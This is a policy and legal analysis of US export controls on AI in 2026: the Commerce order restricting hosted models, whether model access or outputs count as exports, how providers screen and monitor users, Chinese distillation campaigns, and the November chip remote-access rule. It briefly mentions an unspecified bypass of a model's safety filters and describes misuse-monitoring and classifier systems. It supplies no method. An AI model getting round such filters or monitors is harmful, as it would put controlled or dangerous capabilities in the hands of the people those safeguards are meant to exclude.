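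Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere would get the models, but he restricted access by everyone who was not a US person, including Britons in Britain and Anthropic's French or Indian engineers in San Francisco. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk, but found no precedent for using this provision to cover every foreign person in the world.

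The best defense of the order's breadth is that a ban on Russian customers would not keep out a Russian intelligence officer who opened an account through a German company. This argument is much weaker for Anthropic's employees, whom the company had hired and could supervise, and Commerce dropped that part of the order for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

Both provisions regulate exports, reexports and transfers. If Anthropic exports nothing when it answers a foreign customer, neither gives Commerce power over the answer, however serious the risk. Section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts Americans' support for foreign military intelligence, applies even without an export, but it would not stop Anthropic from serving an ordinary customer in Toronto.

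### The weights as the controlled item

Export law applies more easily to model weights than to any other part of an AI system, because someone can copy them and send them abroad. Rozenshtein considers the weights the actual item of technology. If Anthropic had emailed Fable 5's weights to London, that would clearly have been an export.

BIS still had 4E091, its control list entry for model weights, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* assumed that the agency had rescinded it in May 2025. The entry would not have helped Commerce much, because it did not restrict hosted models or the permanent foreign staff of American companies.

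Customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign staff who worked with them directly. The government had a plausible case under the deemed export rule for those employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the bypass, and would make it harder for American laboratories to recruit abroad.

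Lutnick's letter restricted the "models" rather than the weights. Mayer Brown believed this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology. In the EAR, technology is know-how for some other item, but Lutnick did not name any items that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were supposed to help people make or use. The EAR's definition of technology has mentioned "models" since at least 1996, long before AI models of this kind existed.

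### Access as a release

Commerce could also argue that letting a foreigner use a model "releases" it, but a release has to reveal technology or source code. A customer in Paris who types a question into Fable 5 gets text back and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

BIS's positions count against calling model access a release. In its three cloud opinions, which were still on its website in June 2026, BIS treated the use of a program on an American server as a service. In its 2016 rule, it said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review concluded that calling model access a release would be "a considerable stretch".

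Congress had also been considering whether to give BIS this power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill then went to a Senate committee. Mayer Brown saw it as a sign that BIS did not already have the power. The bill's passage is reasonable evidence of what the House believed, but legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and a court would still have to interpret the existing statute.

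Commerce's best reply is based on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers and can acquire some of the original's ability without seeing its weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. On this view, a customer who can ask millions of questions is gradually receiving the technology.

Harvard Law Review compares distillation with recovering source code from object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes do this, but the deemed export rule still exempts object code. If the possibility of difficult extraction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one. The comparison is less helpful for customers abroad, since sending object code out of the country is an export, but those customers do not receive the model's object code. Even if distillation counted as a release, it would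 justify limits on customers who collect answers in bulk, but not a ban on a Canadian programmer asking for help with a bug.

Anthropic might also have invoked the published exclusion, which Harvard Law Review calls a "plausible out" because so many people could use Fable 5. This defense looks weak because Fable 5's users could obtain only its answers, not the model itself, and Mythos 5 was not open to the public.

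Sanctions law covers remote use more directly, and the Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But the emergency powers behind many sanctions do not extend to "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### Answers as controlled technology

Commerce would not need to show that access releases the model if the model's answers could be controlled technology. For example, a customer abroad might ask a hosted model how to make a milling machine more precise, and the model might supply an unpublished technique that takes the machine past the control list's precision limit. If an engineer in Ohio emailed the customer the same explanation, the engineer's company would be exporting technology. The EAR's definition of technology depends on what the information is for, so it should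 not matter that a model wrote it.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case for this view. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, worked with an expert on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) to test models from four leading American developers. They asked straightforward questions about several kinds of military equipment and did not try to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category. The researchers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, so the tests do not show how useful it is.

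Who counts as the exporter of such an answer is less obvious. BIS said in 2009 that a cloud provider was not normally the exporter of what its customers produced on its computers. Just Security argues that an AI company is in a different position, because it built the system that supplies the information and decides who may use it, while the foreign user is only the recipient. The distinction is sensible because an engineer who runs a design program on a rented server brings her own knowledge to the work, while someone who asks a model for a missile design may bring none. If the company is the exporter, it could face civil penalties even when a user tricked the model, because the government does not have to prove fault in civil cases.

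AI companies would often rely on the exclusion for published information, since their models learn largely from public text. Just Security argues that the exclusion may not always apply. A model can combine scattered facts into a procedure that nobody has published, and a private answer to one person is not itself a publication. The ITAR's list of publication channels is also narrower than the EAR's. Someone would have to examine each answer to know whether the exclusion applies, and experts can spend hours classifying a single document. The company would also need to know the user's nationality and location. Just Security therefore recommends that officials concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and not expect perfect compliance.

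This theory fits Lutnick's letter badly, because he did not restrict particular answers or say which controlled items they would help to develop. Hacking tools would have been the most obvious candidate, since BIS's controls on "intrusion software" could cover a model's explanation of how to build an exploit. But exemptions from those controls, including License Exception ACE, would have allowed many of the exchanges the order stopped.

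Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could justify a complete ban as a precaution, because keeping foreigners out is the only safe course if Anthropic's filters cannot reliably stop a model from giving them controlled answers. The strength of this argument depends on the disputed facts about the bypass. BIS's position on potential access is also an obstacle, because the answers that worry the government do not exist until somebody asks for them.

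### The lawsuit and the power that remains

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion had built its product with Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to set aside the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act and emergency powers law, and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions.

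Legion dropped the case after the models came back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided whether answering a prompt is an export. Zimmermann's case ended similarly 30 years earlier, when prosecutors dropped it without a ruling on whether posting a file was an export. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer negotiating to suing, and a customer loses its reason to sue once service resumes, so short orders like this one could repeatedly escape court review.

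Legion's lawyers pointed out in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the June 30 letter set no criteria for a new order and gave companies no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. They also saw a conflict with President Trump's June 2 executive order, which set up a voluntary program for the government to examine advanced models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The program is less voluntary now that the government has shown it can take a model offline within hours.

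On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. This suggests that the threat of an order may be enough to make a company limit a release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite optimal. European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models.

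Mayer Brown suggested a more predictable method, in which BIS would identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and put models with those features in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that no other entry covers. Developers would then know before a release whether their model needed a license, although BIS would still have to establish that serving it to a foreign customer was an export.

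## Keeping barred users off hosted models: what providers can enforce

Any rule that bars some people from a hosted model depends on the provider being able to tell them apart from everyone else. Anthropic could not do this in June 2026, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. A provider can still refuse requests, log them or close accounts, but how effective these measures are depends on what it knows about its users.

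### What each check establishes

The simplest check is a country block, which refuses connections from places the provider doesn't serve. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude China, but some people there still use ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. A block checks where a connection appears to come from, which reveals little about who is using the computer. The address checks that the 1996 encryption rules required of download sites had the same limitation.

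Payment details are useful for linking accounts to one another, but they don't show whom a customer works for. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that accounts the company traced to the Chinese developer DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* describes an identity check that the company is introducing for some uses. An individual has to show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The check is good evidence that a real person holds the document, but it can't show who will use the account afterwards. A registration number shows that a company exists, but someone still has to find out who owns it.

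Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have therefore excluded any organization controlled by owners in an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including any more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those regions. BIS's chip rules similarly take into account where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. Ownership limits do not cover an independent company that resells access to a Chinese customer, and Anthropic found one resale network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

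The most thorough check is to approve each customer in advance. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 and its two successors only to approved partners, according to the November 2026 list in its *Covered Models*. Vetting can establish which organization will get the model and what it plans to do with it. But the organization decides which employees use it, and someone using a stolen employee password looks like an authorized user. Vetting is also too slow for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

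Providers can also monitor what customers do. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default, and automated systems search them for signs of misuse. Some misuse shows up only across many requests, so checking each request and then discarding it would miss it. Retained records can also reveal a stolen account through changes in how it is used, but they don't show the user's nationality.

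### Why nationality is the hardest thing to establish

Export law distinguishes people by citizenship and permanent residency, which most of these checks don't establish. Anthropic's identity check accepts a driver's license, which an American citizen, a green card holder and a foreign student can all get from the same state.

Passports are better evidence but still incomplete. A Chinese passport doesn't show whether its holder has a green card and therefore counts as a US person. A Canadian passport doesn't show whether its holder has since become a permanent resident of another country, in which case that country is the one that counts under the EAR. Under the ITAR, every citizenship a person has ever held also matters, and no single document records them all. To determine a user's status, a provider would have to collect immigration papers and keep them up to date, but Anthropic says it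 asks only for the minimum it needs to confirm who someone is.

Many users also have no account with the provider. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note on the June order, points out that companies build models into sales platforms, coding systems and automated agents. A foreign contractor might use a restricted model through one of these tools without knowing it. The provider sees only the company's account, so it would have to rely on the company to check its staff. When the Commerce Department restored approved organizations' access to Mythos 5, it avoided this problem by letting their foreign employees use the model too.

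### How ability leaves without the weights

A provider can close an account but can't take back the answers its model has already given, and those answers can be used to train another model through distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists several things a developer can have a stronger model do: write training examples, show its reasoning, remove errors from existing data and grade another model's attempts at a problem.

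A hosted model's reasoning is valuable for training other models because it shows how to solve a problem as well as the answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. The model at first solved 0.76 percent of a set of school-level math problems. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3.43 percent, while training on worked solutions from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models raised it to between 52 and 55 percent.

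On a harder set of problems, the same model scored only 12 to 16 percent when trained on worked solutions, compared with 11 percent when trained on final answers alone. The test shows that a model's answers can pass on a great deal of ability, but that a small model may not be able to learn the more difficult skills.

American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights from insiders and hackers. Those defenses don't stop distillation, because a developer needs only an account to collect a model's outputs.

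### What the laboratories and the government reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, which it did not sell in China. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through a combined total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in ordinary use.

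Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that models process. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens in the training stage that taught its R1 model to imitate good solutions, according to CNAS.

Anthropic used its records to attribute the accounts to particular companies, but could not use them to stop the campaigns early. It identified MiniMax before that company had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation, though OpenAI and Google have also reported large distillation campaigns.

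In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew, and they called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

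Some of the details are hard to reconcile. The agencies listed the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025. They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot had already denied in July that it built K3 by distillation, and by then Fable 5 had been available for only about a month in total. That could be long enough to collect a lot of answers, but it leaves little time to train on them.

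China's Commerce Ministry replied on September 9 that the allegations were groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The ministry was right about the technique, but the American complaint was mainly about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

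Military researchers have distilled American models too. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In one paper, members of a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize sensitive source code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries, to run entirely inside military networks. The unit may not have gained much, because GPT-3.5 was old and fairly weak. But American rules on military intelligence are meant to exclude users like this unit. OpenAI also had no way to switch off the resulting model.

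### Whether distillation narrowed the gap

American officials believe that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones, according to the official who described the Chengdu talks. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors, including better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Nobody outside the companies can test either claim directly. According to CNAS, a proper experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outside researchers don't have the model or the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues instead that companies in a highly competitive market would not have put so much effort into distillation unless it was worthwhile. This is reasonable evidence that distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much.

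The best numerical estimate of how much computing distillation saves comes from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that distillation could let a company get close to the leading models with several times less computing, and with much greater savings on a narrow skill. According to the paper, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.AI, did together. The paper doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold difference and calls the evidence patchy.

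Distillation also seems to help more early in training than later. A developer's essay, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the largest gains come later, when the model practices on problems whose solutions a computer can check. That stage requires a lot of computing, and a company cannot skip it by copying answers.

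The amount of distillation also varied between companies. Lambert judged in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's use, as Anthropic reported it, would have a negligible effect on its next model, while Moonshot's and MiniMax's use was much broader. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that the campaigns were serious but could not fully explain Chinese progress.

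A White House memorandum that month said distilled models only appear to match the originals on selected tests. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.AI's GLM 5.1.

On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. The figures suggest some narrowing, though they compare different groups of models. They are also consistent with distillation having helped Chinese companies keep pace while chip controls held them back, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much effect either has had.

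### Limits on users and limits on uses

Besides using country blocks, ownership rules and identity checks to limit who may use a model, providers can limit what anyone may do with it. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests and use classifiers to block those it would otherwise answer. These tools don't depend on knowing a user's nationality, so they apply equally to an American criminal and a Russian officer.

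A user's purpose is harder to judge, because a program's owner and an attacker may both ask a model to find the program's security flaws. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the limit still doesn't reach the dangerous ones. The drawback is that honest programmers have their blocked requests answered by the older Opus 4.8 instead.

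Limits on use therefore suit subjects that are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as building a biological weapon. They do little about an ordinary request that matters only because of who is asking. A Chinese army unit planning fuel deliveries may type nearly the same question as a trucking company, so the provider has to know who the unit is to refuse it.

Providers that offer vetted access relax the limits on use for customers they have checked, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5's partners. If the vetting fails, the wrong user gets a more dangerous product.

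Distillers, who train models on another model's answers, can break limits on both who may use a service and what they may use it for. Anthropic excludes Chinese-controlled companies, and its terms and OpenAI's also restrict the use of answers to build competing models. A classifier that checks one request at a time is unlikely to detect distillation, because each prompt can look like ordinary work. Anthropic identified the distillation campaigns from the volume and repetition of requests across hundreds of accounts, which it could not have done without records.

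Those records are often incomplete. CNAS noted in June 2026, for example, that when customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon receives the requests and promises not to share them with Anthropic. Anthropic has since extended its 30-day retention rule to its most capable models on cloud platforms. The agencies' September advisory urged providers to share signs of distillation with one another. It also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which could spoil an honest customer's work without the customer knowing.

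### When the customer keeps the records

Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to Anthropic's retention rule because they have their own duties of confidentiality. Both leading providers responded with systems that search for misuse across many requests without letting the provider's staff read them.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a misuse-monitoring system that leaves content on the customer's systems or stores it under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives a short signal giving the type and severity of the suspected misuse, and can decide whether to act.

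Under the plan in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, announced in September 2026, the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account. Automated monitoring sends its warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. This should work well against a thief using a stolen password, because the customer wants to catch the thief, but less well if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, because they may receive the warnings.

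Even under these arrangements, the model stays on servers that the provider or its cloud partner runs, so they can cut the customer off. A provider that installs the weights on a customer's isolated network loses that ability. It can't see the requests, it needs the customer's cooperation to update the classifiers or delete the model, and it may not be able to stop the customer from removing the safeguards.

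On a classified American network, however, limits on users can be stronger than on any public service. The government ordinarily gives security clearances only to citizens and checks each person before granting access, so it has already established nationality. Limits on use are harder for a provider to enforce, because the agency running the model also decides what to do with it. A provider that objects to certain uses, as Anthropic did to domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, would have to prohibit them in the contract and then rely on the agency to comply.

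## Renting chips abroad: the remote access rule of November 2026

A company that hosts its own AI model can refuse a customer or block a request, but one that rents out chips gives the customer the means to train and run any model. Until late 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced American chips abroad, even though suppliers needed a license to sell them the same chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted such rentals on November 19, 2026, with an interim final rule that added section 744.24 to the EAR.

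The new section regulates the chips and does not define remote access as an export. Anyone who exports or reexports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that will supply "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. BIS decides applications case by case, so it may approve some of these arrangements.

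### What counts as significant

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS has used since 2023 to decide which chips to control. A chip's TPP is its theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. A customer would therefore reach the threshold with about 760 H100s, or with half as many chips of twice the TPP.

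This is a small amount for a data center. About 95 servers would hold 760 H100s and draw a little under one megawatt, about a tenth of the level at which BIS's 2025 guidance advised extra checks. At their theoretical peak, the 760 chips would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold can still train small models or adapt a large open one, but it can't train a leading model from scratch in a useful time.

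TPP measures speed, not total computing. A customer renting 700 H100s for a year would therefore stay below the threshold, and one renting 800 for a weekend would exceed it, although the first would get about 160 times as much computing.

Operators cannot always avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Suppose a Japanese cloud company rents 400 H100s in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka to a Shanghai company. If the sites are linked, the rule applies because the total is about 12.7 million TPP, whereas separate sites would each supply only about 6.3 million.

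The new section also covers renting chips to run a finished model, which BIS's May 2025 policy statement did not. BIS said this use could support cyber espionage and weapons development.

### Whose customers, and who has to know

The ownership test follows the existing rule on chip sales. A Singapore company that belongs to a Shanghai group counts as Chinese, while an independent Singapore company founded by Chinese engineers does not. A company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, as Manus did, might also fall outside the rule if it kept no Chinese parent.

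The requirement also applies to access through a middleman, because section 744.24 covers "direct or indirect" access. If a data center rents chips to a reseller in Dubai and knows that the reseller will pass the capacity on to a company in Beijing, the data center has to treat the Beijing company as the customer. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns or controls them.

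The license requirement depends on what a person knows at the time of the transaction. If Nvidia sells chips to the Japanese company and has no reason to expect large Chinese customers, Nvidia needs no license under this section. But if the Japanese company later starts serving such a customer, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips. The company running the data center then has to get a license, even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

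BIS also removed the usual allowance for small amounts of American content, so a foreign server maker can't avoid this control by building covered American chips into a more valuable machine.

### Existing services and recommendation systems

Data centers that were already supplying this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators who need more American chips, so an operator with no plans to expand might continue without a license.

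BIS also commented on whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, making assertions that Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable. Data centers that relied on BIS's old opinions that cloud computing was not an export may therefore face disputes over past contracts as well as future ones.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose products and videos for their users. BIS said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption applies only to computing power that the customer uses exclusively for this purpose and comes with reporting duties, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

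Exclusive use will be hard to confirm. The same chips can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night, and a cloud provider often can't see what its customers are running. An operator could ask for a written promise but would have few ways to check it.

### Licenses for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, no matter who will use them. BIS said these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sold there might end up with someone else. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

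Companies headquartered in the United States don't need this license if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a license under section 744.24 before using newly imported chips to serve a large Chinese customer.

The two controls support each other. Because every shipment to Malaysia needs a license, BIS can ask about an operator's customers before the chips leave. Section 744.24 applies to data centers everywhere, so a Chinese company gains little by moving its rentals to a country outside the five. The drawback is that a Brazilian university or a Thai bank with no Chinese connections now needs permission to buy the same chips.

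### The bill in Congress

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Under BIS's cloud opinions, renting out chips did not appear to be any of these. Many members of Congress concluded that the department needed a new power.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 statute to let Commerce control remote access itself. The bill covers foreigners who use a controlled item over a network, such as the internet, from somewhere other than the item's location. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, and it went to a Senate committee. In November BIS issued its rule under the 2018 statute.

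The rule shows that BIS could do much without the bill. A chip has to reach a foreign data center before anyone can rent it there, and BIS already had power over that shipment. The legal argument is harder for chips already in place, because BIS has to treat a new customer's access as a transfer. The 2018 statute supports this reading by defining an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, but a data center operator could reply that a rental is only a service.

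The rule also leaves a large gap in the United States. If an American company buys chips from an American supplier and installs them in Virginia, nobody exports them, and there is no in-country transfer because that term covers only transfers within a foreign country. A Shanghai company could apparently rent a thousand H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, while the same rental in Tokyo would require one. The end-use rules on weapons and military intelligence could still apply to the American provider. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate both rentals the same way.

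According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. Remote use of ordinary software on an American server still isn't an export, and the rule does not apply to customers below the threshold.

How the rule applies to hosted AI models is less clear. A foreign customer who sends prompts to a model uses the provider's chips indirectly, but most customers use only a tiny share of them. A Chinese company that ran a popular app on a model hosted in Singapore might use enough to raise the question of whether it has remote access to the chips. Under the Remote Access Security Act, Commerce could argue more directly that such a customer has remote access to the model's weights. It had no such provision to cite when it restricted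 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

### An unusual rule

BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, but they have to comply in the meantime. Morrison Foerster suggested that they concentrate on the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites.

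*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS's staff will still have to interpret the text and decide on license applications.

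The timing was also political. BIS released the rule on the day President Trump left to meet President Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips.

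### How companies and governments responded

Chinese companies expected the rule to hurt them. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that Alibaba, which runs data centers in many countries, said the rule could affect some of its expansion plans abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models. Lau's statement is better evidence than a lobbying statement, because companies usually have reason to play down bad news on earnings calls. But he spoke within days of the rule's release and could only guess at the size of the delay.

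The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated in October that chips in overseas data centers could provide about one-third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The rule may not cut off all of that, since BIS may grant licenses, some rentals will qualify for the recommender exemption, and some customers will find ways around the rule. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, said that Chinese AI companies still depended heavily on Nvidia's best chips. Losing access to rented Nvidia chips gives these companies another reason to buy Alibaba's AI chip, which Alibaba's chief executive calls the most powerful in China.

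China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures. Singapore's government defended the country as a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It was also reviewing the details with American officials. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) thought the restrictions could damage the region's reputation and slow its AI plans, though the article also described them as a chance for governments there to tighten their own oversight.

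BIS has given those governments a reason to help by saying it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysian or Thai officials can inspect a data center and its contracts much more easily than officials in Washington. But they would be enforcing an American rule against customers their own countries have tried to attract.

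### Where evasion is likely

BIS had already relied on data centers to screen their users. A January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China required buyers to use strict customer checks to keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. Section 744.24 extends that kind of duty to operators around the world, many of whom have never dealt with BIS.

Large training runs are the easiest rentals to police because they are easy to notice. The customer could still hide behind a shell company with a plausible owner, but an operator that rents a large part of its building to one customer has few customers to investigate.

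Running a finished model is easier to divide up, because separate groups of chips can answer separate users. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and serve its customers from all of them. Each rental would be below the threshold, and no operator would need to know about the others. If the company used its own network to balance work between the sites, BIS might argue that the sites were linked, but it would first have to discover the arrangement. It would have no routine way to do so unless operators report rentals below the threshold.
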